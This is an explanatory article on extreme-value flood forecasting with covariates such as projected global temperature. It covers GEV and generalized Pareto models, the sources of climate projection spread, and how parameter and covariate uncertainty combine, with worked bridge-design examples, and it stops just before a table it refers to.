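# Extreme-value forecasts that depend on projected covariates: how the uncertainties compound

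## Extreme-value models whose parameters depend on a covariate

Extreme-value analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates how large rare events can be and how often they happen, including events larger than any on record. Engineers use it to size dams, sea walls and storm drains. Traditional models assume that the probability of an event of a given size stays the same from year to year. Many newer models let that probability vary with a covariate, another measured quantity such as global temperature.

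An engineer is designing a bridge that should still stand in 2070. The design standard is the 100-year flood, the flow that the river has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding in a given year. Using eighty years of flow measurements, the engineer has fitted a model in which floods grow with global temperature. To estimate the 100-year flood for 2070, the engineer needs a temperature from a climate projection, and projections differ. The four emission scenarios in Robin, Vrac and colleagues (2025), *A Bayesian statistical method to estimate the climatology of extreme temperature*, reach from 1.8 to 5 degrees Celsius above the 1850–1900 level by the end of this century. The flood forecast is therefore subject to uncertainty in both the temperature projection and the flood model. A longer river record will not help much if most of the uncertainty comes from the temperature, nor will a better climate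 projection if most of it comes from the flood model.

### Annual maxima and the 100-year event

The usual starting point is the largest value in each year, such as the highest daily flow or the hottest day. Keeping one number a year throws away most of the data, but a theorem makes up for the loss. As Dupuis, Engelke and Trapin (2022), in *Modeling panels of extremes*, set it out, suppose that the maxima of ever larger blocks of independent observations, after recentring and rescaling, settle down to some limiting distribution. Then that limit must belong to one family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whatever the original data looked like. Under it, the probability that the annual maximum $M$ stays at or below a level $x$ is

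$$P(M \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

for every $x$ that keeps the square bracket positive. When $\xi$ is zero the formula turns into $\exp\{-\exp[-(x-\mu)/\sigma]\}$.

The location $\mu$ sets the distribution's position, and the scale $\sigma$ sets its spread. The shape $\xi$ controls the tail and matters most for rare events. When $\xi$ is positive, the variable has no upper limit and the tail thins out slowly, with infinite variance if $\xi$ is at least one half. When $\xi$ is zero, there is still no upper limit, but very large values become rare much faster. When $\xi$ is negative, the variable has an upper limit of $\mu - \sigma/\xi$. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) reports that analysts have often found positive shapes for rainfall and negative ones for temperature.

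Turning the formula around gives the return level, the size of event that a year has a 1 in $T$ chance of exceeding:

$$z_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left\{-\log\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right\}^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

The 100-year flood is $z_{100}$. Suppose the engineer's river has a location parameter of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a scale parameter of 300. The return levels, in the same units, then depend on the shape parameter as follows.

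| Shape | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,600 | 2,110 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 0 | 1,680 | 2,380 | 3,070 | none |
| 0.1 | 1,760 | 2,750 | 3,990 | none |

The shape parameter hardly matters at the 10-year level, where the highest figure is about 10 percent above the lowest. At the 1,000-year level the gap is about 60 percent. An eighty-year record will hold around eight floods above the 10-year level and quite possibly none above the 100-year level, so the data constrain the shape parameter least, even though it has the most influence on the estimate.

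### Events over a threshold

Annual maxima waste information when a single year brings two or three great floods. The main alternative keeps every event above a high threshold $u$ and models how far each one goes beyond it. For a high enough threshold, the excesses follow approximately the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X \le x \mid X > u) = 1 - \left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma'}\right]^{-1/\xi}$$

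The shape $\xi$ has the same meaning as before, while the scale $\sigma'$ depends on the threshold. The formula gives the size of an event that has occurred, so the analyst also needs the rate of events. If the river passes the threshold $\lambda$ times a year on average, the level it exceeds once in $T$ years on average is $u + (\sigma'/\xi)[(\lambda T)^{\xi} - 1]$.

Both distributions are exact only in the limit of increasingly long blocks or high thresholds. Because real records are finite, the analyst has to choose a threshold low enough to leave sufficient events to fit, but high enough to exclude ordinary events that may be of little use for describing the extreme ones.

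### Letting the parameters move

A stationary model gives every year the same $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$. A non-stationary model lets at least one of them depend on a covariate $X$, most simply through the location:

$$\mu(X) = a + bX$$

This fitted relation is the link, and its slope $b$ is the change in the location per unit of covariate. If $X$ is global warming in degrees, $b$ is in cubic metres per second per degree. The scale can also depend on $X$. Robin and colleagues, for example, write $\log \sigma = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1 X$, which keeps the scale positive, and hold the shape constant. Analysts often hold the shape constant because a short record is barely enough to estimate a single value of it, let alone a trend.

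The effect on the far tail depends on which parameter changes. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) compares the effects of changing each one. A change in location shifts every return level by the same amount. An increase in scale raises return levels at long return periods and lowers them at short ones. A moderate change in shape has almost no effect on return levels at periods below ten years but a large effect at long periods.

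Physical reasoning can narrow the choice. In their *Extreme event attribution protocol* (2020), a guide to estimating how much climate change has altered the odds of a particular weather event, Philip and colleagues shift the whole distribution with global temperature when they study heat. For rainfall, they multiply location and scale by the same exponential factor, which keeps rainfall from going negative and reflects the physical law that warmer air can hold more moisture. They acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to check, because testing them requires a large amount of climate-model output that shows a trend.

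When the parameters depend on a covariate, a return level applies to a particular value of that covariate, such as its value in a given year. The 100-year flood for 2070 is the flow with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in 2070. Return levels can differ greatly between years. In *Modeling Non-Stationary Temperature Maxima Based on Extremal Dependence Changing with Event Magnitude* (2020), the hottest day of 2019 at one central European weather station exceeded the 1,000-year level for 1950 but barely reached the 100-year level for 2018.

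### From the calendar to the climate

The simplest covariate is the calendar year. In *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) fit a model of this kind, with a gamma distribution instead of the GEV, to the River Ouse at Skelton in England. They find that the 50-year flood rose by about half between 1900 and 2018, from 0.123 to 0.183 cubic metres per second per square kilometre of catchment. Future values of the year are known, so this covariate does not have to be projected. But a trend in time does not identify its cause, and extending it to 2070 assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace.

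*Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known criticism of the older approach, which assumed no trend. Water engineers had relied on stationarity, the idea that rivers vary within fixed limits that can be estimated from past records. Milly and colleagues argued that climate change meant stationarity should no longer be the default assumption, and that a replacement was urgently needed. The world was then spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

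If the climate drives the change, a climate variable is the natural covariate. Philip and colleagues point out that a straight line in time misses the fact that warming has sped up, and that its slope depends heavily on the starting year. They use global temperature instead, smoothed over four years to remove El Niño fluctuations. A climate covariate also lets forecasters use climate projections as inputs to the model, as Slater and colleagues explain, which is the larger advantage for forecasting.

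Slater and colleagues cite a growing literature in which non-stationary models, misapplied to short records, only add uncertainty. They also warn that an apparent shift over thirty years may prove temporary in a hundred-year record. The US Geological Survey (USGS) tested time and climate as covariates for rivers in nine states in *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025). Where both methods were usable, they gave similar estimates of the 1-percent flood for 2020, the last year of the data. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because time and climate have moved together within the record, leaving little room for the estimates to differ. They can diverge by 2070, when the climate-based model's estimate will depend on how much warming has occurred.

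### Known in fitting, unknown in forecasting

To fit the model, the engineer pairs each year's largest flood with that year's observed temperature, treats the temperatures as known, and finds the values of $a$, $b$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that make the whole series of floods most probable. To forecast, the engineer keeps these values and puts a projected temperature, which is uncertain, into $a + bX$.

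The standard calculation treats a projected covariate the same way as an observed one. Robin and colleagues note that the model typically used in attribution studies assumes the covariate is known, so its confidence intervals leave out any uncertainty about it. This omission does limited harm when the question concerns a heatwave last summer, because the temperatures have already been measured. Even then the covariate is not perfectly known, since it should represent the underlying response to climate change and not one year's reading. Robin and colleagues therefore treat the covariate's path as unknown and estimate it together with the GEV parameters.

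Other forecasts have used a single projected path for the covariate. Wong, Klufas and colleagues (2017), in *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard*, modelled storm surges at Delfzijl in the Netherlands and Norfolk in Virginia. The rate, scale and shape of their generalized Pareto model could all vary with the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of air pressure over the ocean that is related to winter storms. They fitted the model to historical values of the index, then projected the 100-year surge to 2065 using values from one run of one climate model. They caution that their results do not account for uncertainty about the future index. Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A safety factor approach to designing urban infrastructure for dynamic conditions*, give much the same warning about the temperatures and ocean indices used in their rainfall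 estimates for storm drains. Both groups set out to include uncertainties that others had neglected, which suggests that uncertainty about the future covariate is easy to leave out.

Choosing a covariate value can be difficult even when no forecast is involved. USGS gives the example of estimating the 1-percent flood under 2020 conditions on the Boone River in Iowa, where floods increase with annual precipitation. The precipitation value could be the measured total for that year (27.8 inches), the mean from the trend line (34.0 inches), or the median from another regression (35.8 inches). Each is defensible, but the flood estimate varies considerably between them. USGS therefore averages over the whole range of precipitation that 2020 might have brought. A smoothed global temperature would vary much less from year to year, but its long-run path would still need a forecast.

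### The tail, the link and the projected covariate

The engineer's forecast can be wrong because of errors in the tail, in the link between the covariate and the parameters, or in the projected covariate. A tail error means that the distribution would be wrong even at the correct temperature. Paciorek and Cooley looked for such errors in 10,560 years of simulated American weather, a record long enough to estimate the 1,000-year rainfall by counting. Fitting a GEV to annual maxima, the most common method in practice, gave estimates that were far too high in the wettest places. Fits to only the few hundred largest daily totals matched the counts well. Both methods worked for temperature. The simulator may have lighter tails than real weather, so the rainfall error may not be the same size in real data, but it arose even with far more data than the engineer's 80 years.

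The link can be wrong in its slope, its form or the choice of covariate. *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) considers time, temperature, sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation as candidates, each acting on any combination of the three GEV parameters, for 29 distinct models. It is often hard to tell from a record which model is right. When Wong and colleagues cut the 137-year Delfzijl record into overlapping thirty-year blocks, the central estimate of the 100-year surge varied between 412 and 490 centimetres. They took this as a reason to try a non-stationary model, though much of the variation could be chance, since the 90 percent interval within a single block was at least 146 centimetres wide. The stationary and non-stationary models received about equal statistical weight. Even where a link is clear, its slope may be uncertain. For the hottest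 days at De Bilt, also in the Netherlands, Philip and colleagues report a trend of two to four times that of global temperature, from more than a century of observations.

The effect of an error in the projected covariate depends on the slope of the link. Suppose that on the engineer's river the slope $b$ is 150 cubic metres per second per degree, warming today is 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels, and the shape is 0.1. The 100-year flood is then 2,750 cubic metres per second now, and in 2070 it would be 2,870 with 2 degrees of warming or 3,020 with 3 degrees. The extra degree therefore adds 150. With today's location held fixed, changing the slope from 100 to 200 adds 180 at 3 degrees of warming, and changing the shape from 0 to 0.1 adds 370. The shape matters most on this river, but if the slope were three times as steep, the extra degree would matter more than the shape. Another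 fifty years of flow measurements would reduce the uncertainty about the shape and the slope, but not about the projected temperature.

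## Where the spread in a projected climate covariate comes from

The temperature that the engineer needs for 2070 comes from a chain of calculations. The chain starts with an assumed path for greenhouse gas emissions, and a global climate model then simulates how temperature, rainfall and wind would respond. The number of further steps depends on the covariate. Global temperature comes almost directly from the climate model, rainfall over a single valley needs another step to convert the model's output into local weather, and simulated river flow needs one more.

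### From emissions to river flow

Many flood studies use Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), a standard set of scenarios labelled by how much extra heating greenhouse gases would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre. The heating levels off under RCP4.5 but is high and still rising under RCP8.5. The paths differ because nobody knows future energy use, technology or policy, but the differences take decades to show up in temperature. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) compared three scenarios that began in 2000 and found that global temperatures were nearly identical under all three until about 2025.

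A climate model takes greenhouse gas levels as input and uses physical laws to calculate how heat, air and water move between the cells of a grid covering the planet. It produces a simulated weather history for each cell. The cells were about 65 to 250 kilometres across in the 37 models used in *Climate change and non-stationary flood risk for the upper Truckee River basin* (Condon, Gangopadhyay and Pruitt, 2015). Clouds are far smaller than that, so modellers approximate their effects, and different approximations lead to different amounts of warming from the same emissions. Research centres around the world run the same scenarios for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) found a wider spread of warming among the models in the project's sixth round than among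 the older models in its fifth.

Even one model under one scenario gives a range of projections. If a centre runs it twice with slightly different starting conditions, the simulated weather soon diverges because the atmosphere and ocean are chaotic, an effect called internal variability. Lehner and colleagues used seven sets of repeated runs, each from a different model and containing 16 to 100 runs. The average of a set shows how the model responds to emissions, and the scatter around the average shows the internal variability. Better models cannot remove this scatter, which Deser, Lehner and colleagues describe in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects* as an irreducible limit on projections, especially for single regions and decades. Internal variability can even reverse a warming trend for a decade or so.

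A grid cell 100 kilometres wide may contain both mountains and desert, and its simulated rainfall may be too high or too low on average. Downscaling and bias correction deal with these problems. Condon and colleagues used both for the Truckee River, which flows from the Sierra Nevada through Reno. They first compared each model's monthly rainfall for 1950–1999 with observations, percentile by percentile. For example, if a model's 90th-percentile January had 200 millimetres of rain and the observed one had 160, a projected January total of 200 would become 160. They then divided the corrected rainfall by the observed rainfall on the same coarse grid, and applied the ratios to an observed map with cells about 12 kilometres wide. The procedure relies on a model's errors staying the same in a warmer climate. Two teams can also get different local rainfall from the same climate model run if they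 choose different observations or correction methods.

Another way to get local detail is to run a finer regional climate model inside the global one. Effenberger and Knutti (2026), in *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections*, compared 31 pairings of six global and six regional models over the Alps and their surroundings. The choice of regional model accounted for more of the differences in present-day wind over land than the choice of global model did. The global model mattered more for the change in wind by mid-century, except in the mountains.

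For floods, the last step is a hydrological model. Condon and colleagues used the Variable Infiltration Capacity (VIC) model, which takes daily rainfall, maximum and minimum temperature, and wind speed. For each grid cell, it calculates how much water evaporates, soaks into the soil or runs off. It then routes the runoff down the river channels to give a daily flow at each gauge. Modellers tune these models to past flows, and a different tuning or model would produce different floods from the same weather.

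### How the balance changes with lead time

Hawkins and Sutton worked out how much of the spread in projected temperature comes from scenarios, from climate models and from internal variability. They took 15 models, each run once under three scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature series:

$$X_{m,s}(t) = x_{m,s}(t) + \varepsilon_{m,s}(t)$$

Here $X$ is the temperature in year $t$ from model $m$ under scenario $s$. The smooth curve $x$ stands for the response to emissions, and $\varepsilon$ is the fluctuation around it. They then wrote the total variance as a sum, which assumes that the sources do not interact:

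$$T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)$$

Internal variability, $V$, is the variance of the fluctuations, averaged over the models. Model uncertainty, $M(t)$, is the variance of the smooth curves across models under the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios. Scenario uncertainty, $S(t)$, is the variance across scenarios of each scenario's average curve. Models that reproduced past warming well get more weight.

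To see the calculation at work, without the weighting, suppose the engineer has these figures for global warming in 2070, in degrees:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower emissions | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Higher emissions | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The scenario averages lie half a degree either side of 2.5, so $S$ is 0.25. The variance across models is 0.11 in the first row and 0.24 in the second, so $M$ is 0.17. Fluctuations in annual global temperature in Hawkins and Sutton's models have a standard deviation of about 0.12 degrees, so $V$ is about 0.01. The total variance is 0.44, which gives a standard deviation of 0.66 degrees. The scenarios account for more than half of that variance.

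The relative sizes of $V$, $M$ and $S$ would be different for 2035. Hawkins and Sutton hold $V$ constant over time, while $M$ and $S$ grow as the projections diverge. For regional temperatures over the next decade or two, nearly all the uncertainty comes from internal variability and model differences. By the fourth decade, model differences are the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, the scenario is the largest source over much of the globe, although model differences are still larger at high latitudes. Using newer models, Lehner and colleagues found that the scenario becomes a larger source than model differences for global temperature around the middle of this century. That would make it the largest source of spread in the engineer's 2070 temperature.

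The sources of spread can contribute in very different proportions when the covariate is local. Averaging over the whole globe cancels much of the internal variability, but averaging over one region cancels less. Rainfall is also noisier than temperature, and Lehner and colleagues found that scenario uncertainty in rainfall is unimportant in most places throughout the century. The scenario could therefore be the main source of spread for a flood model linked to global temperature but hardly matter for a model of the same river linked to local rainfall.

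Internal variability matters even more for extremes themselves. Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022), in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, counted days of extreme rainfall in climate model runs and found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty throughout the century, except in some tropical regions. But part of this variability is the random timing of extreme days, which the GEV distribution in a covariate model already describes, so adding that part to the covariate's spread would count it twice.

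The smooth curve is the weak point of Hawkins and Sutton's method, because a natural swing lasting several decades can look like a response to emissions. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by treating repeated runs of one model as if they came from different models. True model uncertainty is then zero, so any that the method finds is an error. The error peaked at about 10 percent of total uncertainty for global temperature and, depending on the model, at between 10 and 50 percent for the British Isles. Averaging many runs of each model avoids most of this error, but few centres have enough computing time to do so.

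### The covariate route and the simulation route

There is no agreed way to turn climate projections into a flood estimate for design, according to a review by François, Schlef and colleagues (2019), *Design considerations for riverine floods in a changing climate*. The engineer is using one of two common approaches, the covariate approach, which fits a relationship between observed floods and an observed covariate and then applies it to the projected covariate. This requires the climate model to project the covariate accurately but not to simulate floods.

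In the simulation route, the analyst runs a hydrological model on downscaled daily weather from a climate model to produce daily flows for a future period such as 2040–2069. The analyst then fits an extreme-value distribution to the annual maximum flows, often using a separate stationary distribution for each period.

Repeating either route with many climate models and several scenarios shows how much the flood estimate varies with them. The covariate route also lets the analyst calculate parameter uncertainty from the observed record. But it assumes that the link still holds in a climate outside that record, and a failure of the link would not show up in the spread of results. If warming turns snow into rain, the same winter precipitation may produce different floods, and a link fitted to precipitation alone will not account for the change. Averaging covariates over a month or a season can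 also obscure the events that cause floods. The largest flood on record at Reno came at the very start of January 1997, after rain and snowmelt that had begun in December. Condon and colleagues' model, which relates each month's flood to the same month's weather, underestimated it. They consider this harmless for long-run risk because the model can place the flood in the wrong month and still get its size right.

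The simulation route can capture a change from snow to rain because the hydrological model tracks water through the basin day by day. But every flood depends on simulated storms, and Condon and colleagues cite evidence that some climate models underestimate extreme rainfall. If a study uses only one downscaling method and one hydrological model, their errors affect every result but don't appear in the spread. Thirty simulated years are also too few to estimate the shape parameter well, so estimates of the 100-year flood will differ between runs partly by chance. Fitting a single stationary distribution to the whole period also misses any change within it.

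Condon and colleagues combined parts of both routes. Upstream dams had altered the gauged flows, and estimates of the natural flow existed for only six floods, so the team simulated the floods of 1950–1999 by feeding observed weather into the VIC model. They then fitted a GEV model to the simulated floods, with monthly rainfall and temperature as covariates. Any error in the simulated floods therefore affects the fitted relationship between the covariates and flood size.

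They also refitted the link to each of 234 climate projections' simulations of 1950–1999. Under the original link, Reno's design flood of 1,065 cubic metres per second had a return period of 45 years. Under the refitted links, with the same observed weather as input each time, the middle half of the return periods ranged from 28 to 247 years. That range comes entirely from differences in the fitted coefficients, which errors in the climate models and the downscaling helped to cause. A plot of only the spread in the future covariate would not show it.

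### Floods at twelve US National Parks

In *21st Century flood risk projections at select sites*, Van Dusen, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2020) carried out every step of the covariate approach. They chose twelve gauges of interest to the US National Park Service, on rivers that people had altered little, with basins from 49 to 11,560 square miles. For each gauge they took the largest daily flow in every flood season from 1951 to 2005, which gave at most 55 values per site.

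The candidate covariates were average precipitation over the basin and average river flow simulated by VIC, each for the flood season and the season before it. Weather in the earlier season can matter because it builds up the snowpack. Either the location parameter or both location and scale could depend on the covariates, and the shape stayed constant. For each site, Van Dusen and colleagues fitted models with different combinations and kept the one with the best score on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A non-stationary model scored better than the stationary one at all twelve sites. Eight of the chosen models use simulated flow and five use precipitation, including one that uses both.

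Simulated flow was a useful covariate despite strong biases in VIC's flows at several sites, because a covariate only has to rise and fall with the floods. If VIC's flow is always a third too low, a steeper slope in the link compensates, provided the bias stays the same in a warmer climate. At two sites with winter snow, the Lamar River in Yellowstone and Flat Brook in New Jersey, higher flow in the previous season was associated with smaller floods, possibly because the snow had already melted.

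Van Dusen and colleagues used 32 climate models under RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, which gave 64 projected series of each covariate up to 2099. Each year of each series has its own GEV distribution and so its own 1-percent flood. They grouped these floods by scenario and by periods of about thirty years, then plotted the range for each group. Each range covers roughly 960 values and mixes differences between climate models with differences between wet and dry years.

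The projected floods become smaller in the Southwest and larger in the north and east. On the Nisqually and Queets rivers in Washington State the whole range moves up, while on the North Fork Virgin River in Zion it moves down. At Cataloochee Creek in the Great Smoky Mountains the median barely changes, but the range widens. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows at eleven of the twelve sites, which may reflect the climate models' increasingly different responses. The direction of change is generally the same under both scenarios, but the trends are stronger under RCP8.5.

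They also estimated the risk to a structure meant to last twenty years. They repeatedly picked a climate model at random, then a random twenty-year block from its projection, and calculated the chance of at least one flood above the stationary model's 1-percent level:

$$R = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{20}(1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability in year $t$. If $p_t$ is always 1 percent, $R$ is 18 percent, and if $p_t$ doubles, $R$ rises to 33 percent. A few dangerous years can therefore raise the total substantially. On the Merced River in Yosemite, most of the projected 1-percent floods are below the stationary estimate, but some years have higher ones, and those years add to the risk for any structure standing at the time.

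Van Dusen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess parameter uncertainty. They fitted one link per site to about fifty floods and treated it as exact. They also used one downscaling method and one hydrological model, and they used historical wind speeds in the future simulations because the projections had none. Their ranges therefore reflect only the spread in the covariates, converted through a fixed link. Including parameter uncertainty would widen the ranges for both the past and the future, and the projected widening might look small in comparison.

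### Why an ensemble is not a probability distribution

The 95th percentile of one of these ranges is the level that one in twenty of the projected values exceeded. The actual value would have a 5 percent chance of exceeding that level only if the 32 climate models were a random sample of the ways the climate might respond. But they are the models that research centres happened to have built and run, which climate scientists call an ensemble of opportunity.

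Many climate models are also related. Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models through their code, according to Eos, an earth science news magazine. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), they identify 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) notes in its summary of their work that members also project similar warming. If every model counts equally, a large family influences the median and percentiles more than a small one. Errors that all the models share are a bigger problem, because they shift every projection in the same direction and so don't show up in the spread.

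Adding or removing a single model can change the spread considerably. Blanusa and colleagues began with five sets of repeated runs but dropped one model, CanESM5, from their estimate of model uncertainty because it warms far more than most scientists consider plausible. Keeping it would have made the estimate much larger. A less drastic option is to give more weight to models that match past warming. Lehner and colleagues found that this reduced the spread in projected global temperature, especially among the newest models, but how strongly to weight models by their match to past warming is unsettled.

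The true uncertainty may also be wider than the ensemble's spread. Hawkins and Sutton say that their models do not appear to cover the full range of responses consistent with past observations, and that their estimates of uncertainty are probably lower limits. They also note that they measured how much projections differ from each other, not how far the projections are from the truth. Nobody can measure the error of a projection for 2070 until then, and even in weather forecasting, where forecasters can compare spread with error every day, the relation between the two is rarely simple.

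Scenarios are even less like a random sample. They describe what might happen, and their designers attach no probabilities to them. Lehner and colleagues stress that this does not make them equally likely, and that the average over scenarios is no more likely than any one of them. Yet the variance calculation gives them equal weight. In the engineer's table, adding a middle scenario with warming of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 degrees would cut $S$ from 0.25 to 0.17 and the scenarios' share of the total from 57 to 47 percent, although nothing about the future climate would have changed. Reporting separate results for each scenario, as the National Parks study does, avoids this problem, but the engineer has to build the bridge to one height and so must still decide how much weight to give each scenario.

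## How uncertainty in the covariate passes into the tail

Once the engineer has given each scenario a weight, the projections form a probability distribution for warming in 2070. The quick way to use this distribution is to put its mean into the flood model with the best estimates of the parameters. The engineer could instead calculate the probability of a flood for every plausible combination of warming and parameters, then average the probabilities. The two answers differ because the probability of a large flood does not rise linearly with warming. A degree more than expected usually raises the probability by more than a degree less lowers it.

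### Averaging probabilities

Suppose the river would reach the bridge deck in 1 percent of years under low warming and in 5 percent under high warming, and the engineer considers the two equally likely. The chance that it reaches the deck in 2070 is then 3 percent, or about 1 in 33. Averaging the return periods of 100 and 20 years would give 60 years, which greatly understates the risk. Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, points out that an average of return periods has little meaning, and averages probabilities or expected numbers of floods instead. Some studies still report return periods. Kossin, Hall and Thompson, in *Quantifying Hazard Probability and Risk from Ensemble Projections of Downscaled Climate Variables*, combined 21 climate models into one distribution and found that, for a site in New Jersey, the expected return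 period of the historical 100-year flood falls to 15 years by the 2090s. If the models disagree, the average yearly probability must be higher than 1 in 15.

With a continuous range of futures, the average becomes an integral:

$$P(M > x) = \iint P(M > x \mid \theta, X)\; p(\theta)\, p(X)\; d\theta\, dX$$

Here $M$ is the largest flood of the year, $X$ is the covariate, and $\theta$ stands for all the fitted parameters. The densities $p(\theta)$ and $p(X)$ describe the uncertainty in the parameters and the covariate, and multiplying them assumes that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. The result is the predictive distribution. In practice, a computer draws a value for the warming and a set of parameters at random, calculates the probability that $M$ exceeds $x$, repeats this thousands of times and averages the probabilities.

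Using only best estimates tends to make extremes look too rare. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated 5,000 records of 50 annual maxima from a known GEV distribution, fitted each one in the usual way and read off the 200-year level. New values exceeded those levels in more than 1 year in 100, over twice as often as intended, because levels set too low add more exceedances than levels set too high remove. Many studies that use global temperature as the covariate rely on best estimates in this way.

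Researchers disagree about whether the average is the best value to report. Jonathan, Randell and colleagues, in *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold*, compared four ways of calculating a return level, all of which give the same answer when the parameters are known exactly. These include using the mean parameters, averaging the return levels from many sets of parameters, and reading the return level off the predictive distribution. No method had low bias on all three of their measures, but they judged the average of return levels to be probably the best overall. Tendijck, Randell and colleagues, in *Practical non-stationary extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold*, studied simulated storm waves whose size depends on the storm's direction. Most of their estimates were too low, so the predictive distribution reduced the bias by giving higher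 return levels than averaging did.

Jewson and colleagues think bias is the wrong test because it compares an estimate with true parameters that nobody will know. They imagine a government with 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to fail with a probability of 1 percent a year. The government needs the number of failures to match the design, at about ten a year, but it should expect more if the design treats the best estimates of the parameters as exact. Whether failures happen as often as predicted seems the better test for a forecast that someone will use as a probability.

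Studies also differ in what they average over. The engineer needs a forecast that averages over both the model's parameters and the uncertain covariate. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, averaged over the parameters of a generalized Pareto distribution for losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union. They estimated that an event at least as bad as the worst 1 percent would cost between 5 and 37 billion euros, with 95 percent probability. Their version with covariates gives a predictive distribution for a stated covariate value, so if the future value is uncertain, the forecast must also be averaged over its possible values. Thejll, Guttorp and colleagues (2019), in *Non-stationarity in Esbjerg sea-level return levels*, averaged over the covariate. They simulated 10,000 paths of mean sea level at a Danish port up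 to 2100, and for each year of each path drew a storm surge from a fitted GEV distribution whose location depends on that year's sea level.

### The size of the shift and its variance

In the simplest non-stationary model the covariate moves only the location, so the uncertainty can be worked out by hand. Let the estimated slope be $b$ with standard error $s_b$, and the projected change in the covariate be $m$ with standard deviation $s$. If the true slope is $b + e$ and the actual change turns out to be $m + w$, the location shifts by

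$$(b + e)(m + w) = bm + bw + me + ew$$

The errors $e$ and $w$ average zero. If they are independent, the last three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\text{variance of the shift} = b^2s^2 + m^2s_b^2 + s^2s_b^2$$

The covariate's error contributes $b^2s^2$ and the slope's error contributes $m^2s_b^2$. The remaining term, $s^2s_b^2$, comes from being wrong about both at once, and is small unless both are poorly known. Comparing the two main terms gives a simple rule. The covariate contributes more than the slope when

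$$\frac{s}{m} > \frac{s_b}{b}$$

(taking $m$ and $b$ as positive). The units cancel, so the comparison is between two percentages. For any river, a projection that is uncertain by 40 percent contributes more uncertainty than a slope that is uncertain by 30 percent.

The change $m$ must be measured from the centre of the record, which is the average value of the covariate over the years of data. The fitted line pivots around this centre, so an error in the slope has little effect there and more further away. The location at the centre has its own error, which adds to the total but is roughly unrelated to the slope error. Measuring the change from today would leave out the slope error that has built up between the centre and now.

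For the engineer's bridge, the six projections for 2070 had a mean of 2.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.66. If warming averaged 0.6 degrees over the eighty years of flow measurements, $m$ is 1.9 and $s/m$ is about 35 percent. The slope was 150 cubic metres per second per degree, so uncertainty in the projection matters more than uncertainty in the slope only if the slope's standard error is below about 52. The next section considers whether records are long enough to estimate slopes that well. Even if the engineer knew the 2070 temperature exactly, uncertainty in the slope would still add to the variance, by an amount that grows with the square of the warming.

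The errors may not be independent. Suppose the engineer fits the link to observed floods but takes past temperatures from a climate model that warms too fast. The same rise in floods then corresponds to too much warming, so the slope comes out too low, while the projected warming is too high. The errors partly cancel. If the link came from simulated floods instead, a model with more warming might also have a stronger response per degree, and the errors would reinforce each other. Gaunt (2024), in *On the product of correlated normal random variables*, gives general formulas from which the effect follows. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two errors, the mean shift becomes $bm + \rho s s_b$, and the variance becomes

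$$b^2s^2 + m^2s_b^2 + (1+\rho^2)s^2s_b^2 + 2\rho\, b m s s_b$$

The last term can be as large as the main ones. It cannot be assigned to either source alone, so when the errors are correlated, the covariate's share of the variance is not uniquely defined.

### A worked example

On a smaller river, for example, annual floods might follow a Gumbel distribution (a GEV with a shape of zero) with a scale of 20 cubic metres per second. The slope is 10 cubic metres per second per degree, with a standard error of 5, and the projected warming since the centre of the record is 2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected shift is therefore 20 cubic metres per second. The warming contributes 64 to the variance of the shift, the slope 100 and the joint term 16, for a total of 180 and a standard deviation of 13.4. The slope contributes more than the warming, as the rule predicts, because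 its relative uncertainty is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for the warming.

To turn this into flood probabilities, note that far out in a Gumbel tail the chance of exceeding a level $x$ is close to

$$P(M > x) \approx \exp\left(\frac{\mu - x}{\sigma}\right)$$

Raising the location by $d$ multiplies this probability by $e^{d/\sigma}$, whatever the level. With the slope held at 10, the error in the warming gives the location a standard deviation of 8, or 0.4 of the scale. If that error is normal, the multiplier averages $e^{0.4^2/2}$, or 1.08, and its 5th and 95th percentiles are $e^{-0.66}$ and $e^{0.66}$, or 0.52 and 1.93. The table shows these multipliers, relative to the probability at the central estimates, and the corresponding ones for the error in the slope and for both errors together.

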